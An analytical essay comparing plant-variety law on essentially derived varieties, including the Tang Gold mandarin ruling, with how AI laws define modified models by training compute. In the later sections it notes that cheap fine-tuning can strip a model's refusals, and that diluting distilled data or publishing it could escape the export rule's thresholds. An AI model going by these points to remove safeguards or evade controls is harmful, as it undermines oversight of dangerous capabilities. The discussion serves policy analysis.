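In the two gypsophila disputes, the burden of proof would depend on which laboratory's tests were used. Blancanieves and Bambino both exceed 0.90 on Danziger's tests, which would shift the burden to their breeders, but both fall below it on the opposing tests, which would leave the burden with Danziger. CIOPORA asked for a reliable analysis, but a rule for all ornamental crops cannot name the markers in advance the way ISF's protocol for lettuce did.

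Plantum, the Dutch association of companies that produce seeds and young plants, called a general 0.90 unrealistic, although it was a member of CIOPORA. It wanted the owner of the initial variety to show that the accused variety was considerably closer to the initial variety than a representative group of other varieties in the same crop was. This is much like the comparison with other gypsophilas in the Bambino case. Van der Kooij preferred this test to a single number but noted that Plantum did not define "considerably" or "representative". The choice of group matters because a breeder can make almost any pair look suspiciously close by comparing it with distant relatives.

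Plantum also objected to CIOPORA's plans for what breeders call me-too varieties, which come from ordinary crossing but imitate a successful plant. CIOPORA would shift the burden of proof for these if they looked very similar to the imitated plant and their DNA similarity exceeded a threshold agreed for the crop. Plantum feared that the threat of claims would stop breeders from using one another's varieties in ordinary crosses, which the breeder's exemption allows. Another critic, Ghijsen, cited a 1989 UPOV paper that excluded varieties bred by crossing and selection. Van der Kooij thought this exclusion went too far, because copying a successful plant was one of the problems the 1991 rule was meant to address.

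ISF continued to favour separate thresholds for each crop, based on the variation already on the market, and by 2008 it also had one for oilseed rape, at 0.85. Separate thresholds avoid the mistake in the Bambino ruling but require research on every crop. Van der Kooij doubted that breeders were organized enough to agree on a number for each one, and there are many ornamental species, some with small markets.

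Under ISF's arbitration rules, the threshold for shifting the burden of proof can come from an ISF code or guideline, or from an agreement between the parties, so two companies in a crop without a guideline can choose their own. A high DNA score is enough to begin with under section 62A, but ISF's rules require the breeder who brings the claim to supply data showing that the plants are very similar both genetically and in appearance. Given the EU examiners' findings, Danziger could hardly have met that requirement for Blancanieves.

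### When the DNA showed no difference

Thresholds are not in dispute when a laboratory finds no genetic difference between two varieties, because identical profiles meet any threshold. A Dutch judge decided an easy case of this kind in 2008. Van Zanten, which owned the freesia variety Ricastor, accused Hofland of deriving its own variety, Mercurius, from Ricastor. Van Zanten had samples of both varieties collected from several locations and compared by AFLP, along with 25 other freesias on the market. The test showed no difference between Ricastor and Mercurius. Hofland criticized the test but did not produce one with a different result.

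The plants also looked almost the same, matching on 38 of the 39 characteristics that examiners compared. The one exception was the stem, which was slightly rougher on Mercurius. The flowers differed in size, but flower size was not on the examiners' list. The judge ordered Hofland to stop selling Mercurius.

Australian officials reached the opposite result with an equally close DNA match. A government registrar makes the first decision there, and a claim fails if the new variety differs from the initial one in an important feature. Doug Waterhouse, the registrar in 2013, explained the procedure at UPOV's seminar. The owner of the initial variety pays A$800 and presents enough evidence to support the claim, and the other breeder must then rebut it. Either side can take the decision to a tribunal or the Federal Court. Gabrieli knew of no country besides Israel whose statute shifts the burden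 of proof, but Australia's procedure has much the same effect.

One of the three decisions that Waterhouse described concerned a 2012 claim over a red apple mutant. It failed on formalities, because the owner of the initial variety had also bred the mutant and the application showed no Australian right, or request for one, in the new apple. The other two decisions concerned Sir Walter, a popular buffalo lawn grass with more than 60 licensed growers and suppliers. In 2005 the owner of Sir Walter claimed that a grass called B12 was derived from it. B12 had shorter internodes (the stretches of stem between growing points), which averaged 50.4 mm, against 57.1 mm in Sir Walter.

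The owner called the difference cosmetic and said that a trial over one spring and summer could not establish it, because this grass varies so much with its surroundings. The breeder of B12 cited turf research showing that short internodes produce a denser mat, which resists wear better. The registrar considered data from two trials, accepted that the difference was real and important, and dismissed the claim.

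In 2007 the owner tried again, with DNA evidence against a grass called Kings Pride. The laboratory could not tell it apart from Sir Walter with any of the primers it used (short pieces of DNA that determine which parts of the genome a test copies). The breeder of Kings Pride denied selecting it from a stand of Sir Walter. A DNA analysis for the breeder suggested that the two grasses probably had the same mother, or that Kings Pride came from Shademaster, a parent of Sir Walter. If so, they were close relatives, like the sister lines of lettuce, and neither was derived from the other. The laboratory's failure to find a difference between the two grasses could not show which account was true.

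The registrar did not have to choose between them. Kings Pride had longer stolons, the runners by which the grass spreads, and the registrar considered this difference important enough in a lawn grass to dismiss the claim. The registrar therefore did not rule on whether Kings Pride was predominantly derived from Sir Walter.

Longer runners do not obviously make a better lawn. The study that the registrar cited links density to internode length, and in the B12 case it had supported the value of short internodes. Kings Pride had longer internodes than Sir Walter, so on that evidence it should form a thinner mat. The registrar apparently required only that the difference affect how the grass performs, and B12 escaped the rule with shorter internodes than Sir Walter while Kings Pride escaped it with longer ones.

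An Australian registrar might also have decided the freesia case differently. Hofland's one listed difference, a slightly rougher stem, looks cosmetic. But flower size can affect the price of a cut flower, so a registrar looking for important features would have had reason to consider it even though the examiners did not list it.

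## From similarity to the act of derivation and retained traits (2017 to 2026)

The Dutch judges who cleared Blancanieves in 2009 took their limit on visible differences from draft guidelines that UPOV had shelved in 1993. UPOV's official guidance of April 2017 contained the same limit, but UPOV dropped the limit in October 2023. The 2023 text also reduced the role of DNA similarity, giving more weight to how a breeder produced a variety than to a similarity score. In March 2026 the English High Court decided a case that did not require a similarity score.

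### The limit on differences in the 2017 guidance

Under UPOV's 2017 notes, a variety was essentially derived only if it kept "virtually the whole genotype" of the initial variety and differed from it in very few characteristics. UPOV inferred this limit from the treaty's examples, such as selecting a mutant or backcrossing. Few differences alone did not make a variety essentially derived, so a mutant with a single difference could fall outside the rule if it had lost an essential characteristic.

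An accused breeder could therefore defeat the claim by showing either many differences or one that mattered enough. AIPH, an international association of horticultural producers, complained in its article *EDV rules* that the 2017 text left important questions open, including whether the rule should also cover varieties with more than a few differences and what status mutants should have.

### What UPOV changed in 2023

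UPOV's council adopted the new notes on 27 October 2023 after four years of debate, according to Seed World's *Adoption of the new Explanatory Notes on EDVs by the UPOV Council* (2023). Seven breeders' organisations took part, including ISF and CIOPORA. UPOV's office based its *Preliminary Draft Text for the Revision of the Explanatory Notes* (2021) on their joint proposals and on points raised by Argentina, Kenya and Sweden. That draft favoured owners of initial varieties more than the adopted text does.

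| | 2017 notes | 2021 draft | 2023 notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences that derivation may cause | One or very few | No limit | No upper limit under the treaty's third condition |
| Mutants and other varieties with one parent | Outside the rule if they lose an essential characteristic | Predominantly derived, with all differences disregarded | Predominantly derived, but no statement that all differences are disregarded |
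| DNA thresholds | Not mentioned | Possible for varieties with several parents | Possible for varieties with several parents |
| High similarity alone | Not discussed | Does not establish derivation | Does not establish derivation |

The 2023 notes start from the number of parents. A variety with a single parent, such as a mutant or a gene-edited plant, is predominantly derived "per se", whatever its similarity score. The maize guidelines compare lines at 3,072 SNPs, so editing a copied line until it scored below 91% would mean changing at least 277 of them. Under the single-parent rule, the edited line would still be predominantly derived. The owner of the initial variety may still need a DNA test, but to show that the other variety has only one parent.

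For varieties with several parents, the notes say that breeders or authorities "might" define thresholds for each crop to determine predominant derivation. They also warn that high similarity does not automatically mean derivation. Their first example is two offspring of the same cross, the sister-line problem that lettuce breeders had met 20 years earlier.

The notes give two descriptions of how much of the initial variety's genome a predominantly derived variety must keep, and they do not match. It must keep more than ordinary crossing would leave, which is about half, and it must also keep "almost the whole genome". A line from one backcross keeps 75% on average, which meets the first description but hardly the second. Anyone setting a threshold would have to choose one description or pick a value in the wide range between them.

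UPOV's 2023 text still allows the burden of proof to shift. If the owner of the initial variety supplies relevant information about derivation or shared essential characteristics, the other breeder may have to disprove derivation by giving the breeding history of the disputed variety. The 2017 notes gave genetic conformity as an example of such evidence, and the 2021 draft gave DNA analysis. The 2023 text mentions neither in this passage, though it does not exclude them.

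### Convergent breeding

The second example of misleading similarity in the 2023 notes is convergent breeding. It occurs when breeders work independently with a common pool of plants and select for the same goals, such as early ripening, a certain height or suitability for machine harvesting. Their varieties can become very similar even though they have different parents and none of the breeders used another's variety.

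A calculation with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose two varieties from the same pool match at 80% of marker positions, and each round of breeding for the same goals removes 40% of the remaining differences. The share of positions at which they differ falls from 20% to 12%, then 7.2%, then 4.3%. After three rounds, the varieties match at almost 96% of positions, which might look like evidence of copying.

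More markers would not help here, because the two varieties really are that similar. Breeding records can help, and a laboratory can check them against the plants. In the Israeli gypsophila case, DNA showed that Blancanieves could not have come from the parents named for it. The same kind of test could support a breeder who names two parents truthfully, although it could not rule out every other breeding history.

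UPOV gives no figures for how often convergent breeding produces very high similarity scores, and a breeder who has copied a rival's variety could use convergence as an excuse. The problem is probably worst in crops with a narrow gene pool and few commercially successful types, such as Iceberg lettuce. AI has a comparable problem, because developers may train similar designs on much of the same public text.

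### Cheap edits and improved mutants

The case for dropping the limit on differences rests mainly on new breeding techniques. An industry article in Seed World argued that these techniques let breeders introduce many modifications quickly. Under the old limit, a breeder who edited one trait of a successful variety would need the owner's consent to sell the result, while a breeder who edited six might not. Both would have taken nearly all of the original variety's genome, and the second breeder might have done little extra work.

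The article also rejected the idea that the rule exists only to prevent plagiarism. A white mutant of a pink rose and an apple edited to resist scab disease are not copycat varieties, but on this view their breeders still owe something to the owner of the variety they started from. This is a reasonable position on who should be paid, though it gives the rule a broader purpose than Asda's lawyers later did. They described its purpose as stopping competitors from making insignificant changes to successful varieties.

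Breeders of improved mutants have the most to lose from the broader purpose. Without the limit, the owner of a rose is more likely to be able to block the sale of a mutant that another breeder found, even if it opens a new market by growing well in a much warmer climate. The High Court heard of a 2019 paper in which Roberto Manno, an Italian intellectual property lawyer, objected that extending an owner's rights regardless of how many new characteristics another breeder had added went far beyond what lawmakers intended.

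Improvers keep some bargaining power. If the mutant has its own plant variety right, anyone who sells it needs the consent of both owners. Each owner can therefore block the other from selling it, which gives both a reason to agree on a licence. But the owner of the original rose can refuse and go on selling the old variety, while the improver may have nothing else to sell.

The 2023 text also treats the same improvement differently depending on how a breeder obtains it. Editing a resistance gene into a protected variety produces a predominantly derived variety, while introducing the gene through an ordinary cross and years of selection does not. This difference is reasonable because the cross usually retains less of the protected genome, but it may encourage some breeders to choose the slower method.

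Michael Kock, a Swiss patent attorney, proposed a compromise in 2021. According to the High Court's judgment, his framework has a black zone for clear cases of essential derivation, a white zone for clear cases of independence, and a grey zone for cases that need individual decisions. ISF also uses coloured zones for maize, but it sorts pairs by DNA score, whereas Kock's proposal follows the Australian approach of considering whether the new features are important.

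The three zones could spare breeders disputes over obvious copies and obvious innovations. They would help less with valuable mutants, the varieties most likely to end up in court. Asda cited the proposal with approval but conceded that the treaty and the British statute are worded differently from the Australian one. According to IP Australia's *UPOV discussions of the definition of essentially derived varieties (EDV)*, the Australian government lists the definition as a high-priority issue and is still developing policy on it.

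### The European seed industry's position in 2024

Euroseeds, which represents European seed companies, still wanted thresholds after UPOV's revision. Its *Concept of essentially derived variety (EDV)* (2024) supports shifting the burden of proof once two varieties reach a certain genetic similarity. Breeders would set a separate threshold for each species or group of species and review it regularly.

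Euroseeds warned against setting thresholds too low. Even a breeder who is eventually cleared loses time and money in court, and others might avoid using competitors' varieties for breeding. That would weaken the breeder's exemption in practice. This is a good argument for caution, but if the threshold is too high, owners have to prove derivation without access to a competitor's records.

The position paper also uses breeding method as a criterion. Two or more backcrosses to the initial variety typically produce an essentially derived variety, while a single backcross typically does not. Euroseeds gives two lettuce examples in which a breeder improves resistance to downy mildew and leaves the rest of the plant largely unchanged. It classifies the variety produced with one backcross as independent and the one produced with five as essentially derived.

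The line is clear, but when breeders select with DNA markers, the number of backcrosses is a poor guide to how much they have taken from the initial variety. John Stephen Smith worked for the seed company Pioneer Hi-Bred until 2015 and chaired ISF's intellectual property committee. In his replies to the reviewers of *The Future of Essentially Derived Variety (EDV) Status*, Smith (2021) explained that a breeder who uses markers can find plants that keep more than 90% of the variable part of the genome after a single backcross. That is more than the average plant keeps after two backcrosses, yet Euroseeds' rule would still treat such a plant as independent. UPOV noted in its 2021 draft that fewer backcrosses combined with targeted selection could also produce predominant derivation, but it left that sentence out of the final notes.

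Euroseeds also qualified UPOV's single-parent rule. Tomato breeders often take a competitor's hybrid, self-pollinate it for several generations and select a uniform line. Euroseeds does not consider such a line predominantly derived, because it keeps only about half of what the hybrid inherited from its own two parents. A literal reader of UPOV's notes might disagree, since the hybrid is the line's only parent. Euroseeds's position is sensible, because crossing the hybrid's parents again and selecting from the offspring would produce the same kind of line. Deciding whether a variety is predominantly derived therefore requires considering what the breeding method does to the genome, as well as counting parents.

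### Breeding to just below a threshold

Laboratory methods let a breeder select plants with an unusually large share of a protected genome. A breeder who knows the threshold and the markers can also use these methods to keep as much of the protected line as possible while scoring just below the limit. Krieger and colleagues reported in 2020 that maize breeders consult ISF's zones before any dispute arises.

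The breeder can keep more by choosing a different partner for the cross. The maize formula for estimating *p*, the share of the genome that comes from the protected parent, shows how much. With a limit of 91% and a similarity of *s* between the two parents, the largest share a breeder can keep is

*p* = (0.91 − *s*) / (1 − *s*)

If the partner matches the protected line at 82% of SNPs, the breeder can keep only half of the protected genome. If the partner matches at 66%, which is typical of the 26 maize lines in Nelson and colleagues' comparison, the breeder can keep about 73%. The more distant partner lets the breeder keep almost 1.5 times as much of the protected genome with the same score.

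That 73% can also include the most valuable genes, because a threshold limits only how much of the genome the breeder takes. However, a breeder who evades the threshold by using less familiar material may bring in poor traits.

Keeping the markers secret would make such breeding harder, but an accused breeder could not check the test, and a careful breeder could not know in advance how much use of a protected line was safe. A published threshold is fairer to both, although others can then breed specifically to get past it. Smith wanted every party to have access to the markers and nobody to be able to "cherry pick" them for a particular dispute.

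Smith did not think a score could settle the matter, because a court, an arbitration panel or the breeders themselves would still have to decide what words such as "predominant" and "essential" mean.

### From Nadorcott to Tang Gold

The High Court had to interpret "essential" in a dispute over two mandarins. In the early 1980s El Bachir Nadori, a researcher in Morocco, selected a promising tree grown from a seedling of an older variety, Murcott. Farmers who tried it found that the fruit had far too many seeds, and they removed their trees in 1985. That year Nadori sent budwood to the University of California, Riverside.

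Nadori later discovered how to make the variety produce seedless fruit. In 1988 some fruits from out-of-season flowers had no seeds, and in experiments begun in 1989 trees under insect nets produced only seedless fruit. Nets work because the tree cannot fertilise itself but produces fruit even without fertilisation. The mandarin became a commercial success under the name Nadorcott, and Nador Cott Protection owns the rights to it.

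At Riverside, meanwhile, the university irradiated budwood descended from Nadori's shipment, hoping to produce a mutant whose fruit would be seedless wherever it grew. The result was Tang Gold, also called Tango, which received its own EU plant variety right in 2014. Asda sold Tang Gold mandarins in its British supermarkets, and Nador Cott sued in January 2025. Mr Justice Mellor heard the case over two days that November and dismissed it on 12 March 2026, in the first British ruling to interpret the rule on essentially derived varieties.

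Asda accepted that Tang Gold came from Nadorcott, and both sides agreed that the two varieties differ in only two of the characteristics on the EU examiners' list:

- Nadorcott produces plenty of viable pollen, and Tang Gold has little or none.
- Nadorcott has a medium number of seeds after controlled cross-pollination, and Tang Gold has few or none.

They also agreed that the radiation had caused both differences. The fruits are otherwise alike in size, surface and ease of peeling. One of the Riverside scientists who developed Tang Gold had compared it to last year's car with better fuel economy.

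The owner of Nadorcott should have won on most of the tests that breeders and UPOV had proposed since 1991. Tang Gold is a mutant with a single parent, and radiation is a standard way to induce mutations. Tang Gold's two differences would also have fallen within the limit of "one or very few" that had defeated the claim against Blancanieves in The Hague.

### Why Tang Gold was not essentially derived

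The claim failed because of the words "while retaining the expression of the essential characteristics" in the treaty's first condition, which the British statute copies. The judge gave "retaining" its ordinary meaning, so Tang Gold was not essentially derived if it lacked any essential characteristic of Nadorcott, even if the irradiation had caused the loss.

UPOV's new guidance did not prevent the judge's reading. The 2023 notes say that differences resulting from derivation may include essential characteristics, but they say this about the third condition. On the first condition, they only repeat that a derived variety must retain the expression of the essential characteristics. A sentence in the 2021 draft would have helped Nador Cott more, because it excluded all the differences in a single-parent variety from consideration. UPOV did not adopt it, and the notes would not have bound the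 court even if it had.

The judge did use the notes to decide which characteristics were essential. An essential characteristic must contribute to the variety's features, performance or value, and it must be relevant to someone in the supply chain. A mandarin's supply chain includes the growers who buy the trees.

Asda's expert, Rodrigo Latado, described how seeds and pollen affect growers. A Nadorcott orchard needs nets or a gap of two or three kilometres from compatible citrus trees. Some growers leave part of their land unplanted for this reason, and an isolated orchard costs more to run. In some countries, growers could also be prosecuted if their pollen puts seeds in a neighbour's fruit. Tang Gold growers have none of these problems.

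On this evidence the judge found that seediness and pollen viability were essential characteristics of Nadorcott, and that Tang Gold had retained neither. Tang Gold met the third condition, because that condition disregards differences that result from derivation and the two mandarins matched in everything else. The "retaining" clause was therefore the only reason Tang Gold was not an essentially derived variety.

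### Was seediness really essential?

It is strange to call seediness an essential characteristic of Nadorcott when farmers removed the trees because of it and growers now spend money to prevent it. A summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood described seediness and pollen viability as characteristics "sought by growers". One would expect that of essential characteristics, but the evidence showed the opposite.

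Still, the judge's finding fits UPOV's definition fairly well. A serious fault affects a variety's performance and value as much as a strength does. UPOV's 2017 notes had stated that essential characteristics are not limited to those linked with high performance, and gave disease as an example.

A stronger objection is based on how people grow Nadorcott. The judge accepted that all commercial growers isolate or cover their trees, so the mandarins they sell are seedless. Under the statute, the test is whether the derived variety retains the *expression* of a characteristic, and in commercial orchards both varieties express the same one, seedless fruit. The judge replied that Tang Gold growers do not need nets or isolation. That shows why the difference matters to growers, but it does not fully settle which growing conditions count when a characteristic depends on them.

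Nador Cott might have done better if it had presented its case differently. It did not specify which of Nadorcott's characteristics were essential, and did not formally answer Asda's claim that seediness and pollen viability were essential. To save costs, the parties also agreed not to cross-examine the experts. The judge strongly suspected that nets over Nadorcott trees would keep their pollen in, which would have weakened the argument about neighbours, but nobody had explored the point. Another court could view the facts differently without disagreeing about the law.

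The legal reading also has difficulties. Like Asda, the judge reconciled the two conditions by allowing a derived variety to gain essential characteristics but not lose any. Yet Tang Gold can be described as either losing its fertility or gaining reliable seedlessness. Smith had made the same point about disease in 2021, noting that a plant gaining resistance no longer retains its susceptibility. Smith thought this was why the treaty disregards differences that result from derivation.

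Nador Cott was largely right that this reading leaves the exception with little effect. The third condition compares only the initial variety's essential characteristics, so a newly added characteristic would not need the exception. But Nador Cott's reading gives the "retaining" clause no effect, and the judge preferred to give effect to that clause, which Parliament had deliberately copied from the treaty. Both readings are unsatisfactory, and the judge's choice is defensible, but the definition does not clearly require it.

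In practice, the ruling lets a breeder correct the worst fault of a successful variety and sell the result without the owner's consent, while a breeder who adds a trivial leaf spot still needs permission. This rewards useful work, but Tang Gold also gets its taste, juice and easily peeled skin from Nadorcott, and its seller pays nothing for them. The judge gave no weight to the cost of developing Tang Gold because there was no figure to compare it with.

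The same reasoning would be risky in a rule for controlled AI models. Someone who fine-tuned such a model until it stopped refusing dangerous requests would have removed a characteristic that its developer considers essential. On the High Court's reading, the altered model would fall outside the rule, even though it kept the capabilities that were the reason for controlling it.

### A different result under EU law?

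The judge remarked that a court might reach a different result under the EU regulation, which has no "retaining" clause. The judgment's findings suggest this is likely. Tang Gold is predominantly derived from Nadorcott, is distinct from it, and conforms to it once the effects of irradiation are set aside. These are broadly the three requirements of the EU definition. An EU court could still read a requirement to retain essential characteristics into "predominantly derived", or interpret the exception for derivation more narrowly.

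Euroseeds believes that the EU regulation and the treaty impose the same requirements, and it considers varieties produced by mutagenesis to be essentially derived as a rule. The High Court's decision makes this position harder to maintain, at least in Britain. Bosse (2026) argues in *'Tang Gold' is not essentially derived from 'Nadorcott' plant variety* that breeders and other interested parties have largely interpreted the law themselves because plant variety cases are so rare, and that a judge may find that their shared assumptions are not in the statute.

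The choice of law in this case depended partly on when the fruit was sold. Nadorcott's British right began as an EU right and became a separate national right on 1 January 2021, after the United Kingdom had left the EU. If the dispute had concerned only fruit sold in 2020, the court would have applied the EU definition to the same two mandarins.

Spanish courts could provide a comparison, since the owner of the Nador Cott variety has been suing over Tang Gold there since 2008, under a right that comes from the EU regulation. After 17 years the case still had no trial date. A similar case in South Africa, begun in 2014, had not reached a decision on the merits either.

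These delays mattered to the second issue in the British case. An owner can claim against sellers of fruit only if it had no reasonable opportunity to act earlier against those who grew the trees. More than 80% of Asda's Tang Gold fruit came from Spain and South Africa, and Asda argued that Nador Cott could have enforced its rights there. The judge disagreed, and also leaned towards making the seller prove this defence, because a seller knows its suppliers and the owner often does not. Bosse notes that Nador Cott would have been entitled to an injunction if Tang Gold had been essentially derived.

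An appeal on the meaning of "retaining" could therefore reverse the outcome. Nador Cott announced that it would appeal and told Fruitnet, a trade publication, that the court's narrow interpretation discourages investment in new varieties. Fruitnet's *UK judge's decision to dismiss Nador Cott Protection's case* reports that Nador Cott took Sainsbury's to court over Tang Gold in January 2024, so the result would also matter to other retailers.

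No outcome of the appeal appears to have been reported by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether Nador Cott obtained permission to appeal. A successful appeal might not end the dispute, because Asda has separately asked the UK plant variety office to declare the Nadorcott right invalid. The office had not decided that challenge when the High Court gave judgment.

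## How AI rules have defined modified models so far (2024 to 2026)

Lawmakers writing rules for AI models have mostly asked how much computing power someone used to change a model, whereas the English judge in the mandarin case asked which traits the new variety had kept. They measure computing power in operations, the additions and multiplications performed during training, and several of their rules start at 10^26 operations. None of the definitions below involves comparing the weights or outputs of two models to decide whether one came from the other.

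### California's covered model derivatives

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) contains the most detailed definition of a derivative. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. It would have applied to "covered models", which took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. If another company fine-tuned a covered model, its legal position depended on how much computing power it used:

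- With at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, it had made a new covered model and took on a developer's duties.
- With less computing power, it had made a "covered model derivative". The original developer had to take reasonable care that derivatives did not pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or other critical harm.

Unmodified copies were also derivatives, as were copies that someone had combined with other software or changed by means other than fine-tuning.

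A fine-tuned copy counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations *and* cost more than $10 million, which excludes nearly all fine-tuned copies. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million, then $10 million buys 10^25 operations, and only fine-tuning between 10^25 and 3 × 10^25 operations produces a derivative. A model fine-tuned for $1,000 is neither a derivative nor a new covered model. The exclusion looks like a drafting mistake, because elsewhere the bill requires developers to plan for other people removing a model's safeguards.

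The computing limit for fine-tuning in California's SB 1047 changed as the bill went through the legislature. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes an amendment under which a fine-tuned model stopped being a derivative once the fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original model's computing power. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a later version with a fixed limit of 3 × 10^25 operations and no cost condition for fine-tuning. The final bill includes the $10 million condition in its definitions of both new covered models and derivatives. In the definition of new covered models, the condition spares small companies a developer's duties, which was presumably the aim, but in the definition of derivatives it excludes the low-cost modifications that the original developer was supposed to guard against.

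Developers would have estimated these costs themselves. An outside auditor would have checked their compliance each year from 2026, and the state's attorney general could have asked for their full safety plans. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that the actions of a model and its derivatives could be reliably traced to those models. But it gave no method for showing that someone else's model was a modified copy. The owner of a plant variety has to show the equivalent first, that the other variety was derived from theirs.

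### The US export rule of January 2025

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required companies to get a licence before sending abroad the unpublished weights of any model trained with 10^26 or more operations. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office, issued the rule and would normally refuse a licence unless the destination was on a short list of allies. Companies could also use an exemption for recipients based in those countries if they met security conditions.

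The total included the original training and all later training, so fine-tuning could only raise it. A controlled model therefore stayed controlled however much someone changed it. For models made abroad with US chips, a note confirmed that the control also covered fine-tuned and quantized versions (quantized models are stored with less precise numbers). In this respect the rule was much stricter than plant variety law, which leaves breeders free to sell a variety that differs enough from the initial one.

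By contrast, the rule exempted open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. It also exempted models made from them, up to a limit on further training. The Bureau wanted small firms and researchers to be able to adapt published models. The regulation sets the limit at 2.5 × 10^25 operations or "25 percent of the training 'operations' defined in Note 2", whichever is higher. The Bureau's explanation of the rule gives the first figure as 2 × 10^25, probably by mistake.

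The 25% is harder to interpret because the regulation has two passages numbered 2. The one in the notes concerns the number of operations needed to match the most capable published model. The one in the technical notes defines "operations" as everything a model's developers use in training. The National Law Review relies on the first passage and takes 25% of the figure for the most advanced open model. This is the more natural reading, because the exemption is in the note just before that passage. Suppose the best published model took 9 × 10^25 operations, and a company trains it for another 2.8 × 10^25, making 1.18 × 10^26 in all. The added training is about 31% of the published model's figure but about 24% of the total, so it exceeds 25% only on the first reading.

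- If the limit depends on the best open model, 25% of 9 × 10^25 is 2.25 × 10^25. The fixed figure of 2.5 × 10^25 is higher and applies. The company has exceeded it, so its model is controlled.
- If the limit depends on the new model's whole training, 25% of 1.18 × 10^26 is 2.95 × 10^25. The company is below it, so its model is exempt.

A different 25% limit appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule that includes its conditions for approved data centres. Without permission, those centres could not train controlled models outside the allied countries, but they could fine-tune one there using up to 25% as many operations as its original training. This percentage clearly refers to the model the company is modifying.

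Exporters could classify their own models using the Bureau's published guidance, or ask the Bureau to classify them. Neither method required comparing one model with another.

### Counting the teacher's training

A limit on fine-tuning does not cover distillation, which can be done without copying any weights. SB 1047 defined derivatives as copies, so it would not have covered a distilled model. The export rule covered distilled models by adding the older model's training compute to the newer model's total.

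The addition applied when more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model. The developer then had to count the operations that produced the data and, if the other model's weights were also unpublished, the operations that had trained it. Suppose a developer spends 10^25 operations training a small model, 15% of them on the answers of an unpublished model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train. The small model's total becomes at least 2.1 × 10^26, so the model is controlled. If the share were 9%, the total would stay at 10^25, far below the limit.

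The Bureau anticipated that developers might try to avoid the rule by drawing on several unpublished models. If data from those models together accounted for more than 10% of the operations, the largest model's training still counted. But a developer could keep all the borrowed answers and add unrelated training until the answers accounted for less than 10% of the operations. In the example, raising the total from 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^25 operations lowers the share from 15% to about 9.4%, though the small model has learned from just as many of the larger one's answers. The rule also left out published data, so posting the answers online might have been enough to avoid it.

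### A rule that nobody enforced

Companies did not have to comply with most of the export rule until 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still in force on paper a year later. It also found that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule that the department should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury warned exporters that they still faced some legal risk, since the government has five years to bring export cases.

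*Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter, reports that the formal repeal came in late 2026. The repeal was apparently part of a new rule on chips that took effect on 19 November, since Gayed mentions an exemption for American companies in five countries that matches the description of that rule in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The new rule restricts data centres that give Chinese companies, among others, remote access to advanced chips. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not mention model weights. If the repeal covered the entire 2025 rule, the United States no longer has an export control written specifically for model weights.

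No case was ever decided under either American definition. Breeders learned what was wrong with their thresholds partly by losing lawsuits, but nobody has had the chance to learn about flaws in these definitions that way.

### The European one-third test

In the European Union (EU), the AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines that July on who counts as a provider. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission generally presumes such a change when the modification uses more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original.

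It is not entirely clear whether a smaller modification can also qualify. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, describes a case-by-case assessment in which the one-third figure is only a presumption. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that companies become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", specifically when they exceed one-third. The difference matters for a modification that uses little compute but makes a model much more dangerous. A regulator could still argue that the change was significant if the figure is a presumption, but if it is the whole test, the modifier is not a provider.

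The modifier has to do the calculation, and an annex to the guidelines gives two ways to estimate computing power, one based on the hardware and the other on the model's architecture. But many developers do not publish the figure for the original model. According to the law firm Freshfields, a modifier who neither knows that figure nor can estimate it must use as the limit a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. For a model that actually took 3 × 10^26 operations, this lowers the limit by a factor of 30, from 10^26 to about 3.3 × 10^24. The same modification can therefore have different legal effects depending on what the original developer has disclosed.

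The test also depends on who makes the change. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary, explains that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much computing power it uses. When an outside company passes the limit, it becomes the provider of a new model, with duties limited to its modification. Two identical sets of weights could therefore count as an old model or a new one, depending on which company did the further training. That makes sense in a rule for assigning paperwork to the company that has the information, but it would make little sense in a rule meant to determine where a model came from.

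A year after the veto, California passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law sets no compute threshold for a substantial modification, so developers have to judge when a change is large enough to need a new report.

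The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would also make requirements vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A small firm with a modified copy of a very capable model could then face lighter requirements than the large firm that trained the original.

### One model under several tests

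Suppose a developer has spent 3 × 10^26 operations training a model and keeps its weights private. Another company lawfully obtains the weights and makes two versions. It makes the first by training the model further with 5 × 10^25 operations, one-sixth of the original amount. It makes the second by using only 10^21 operations to stop the model refusing dangerous requests. At the price assumed earlier, the first costs $50 million and the second $1,000.

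| Test | Version 1: 5 × 10^25 operations | Version 2: safeguards removed with 10^21 operations |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, earlier draft (25% of the original) | Derivative | Derivative |
| SB 1047, final text (3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million) | New covered model | Neither, as worded |
| EU guidelines, original computing power known | No new provider presumed | No new provider presumed |
| EU guidelines, original computing power unknown | New provider presumed | No new provider presumed |
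| US export rule of 2025 | Still controlled | Still controlled |

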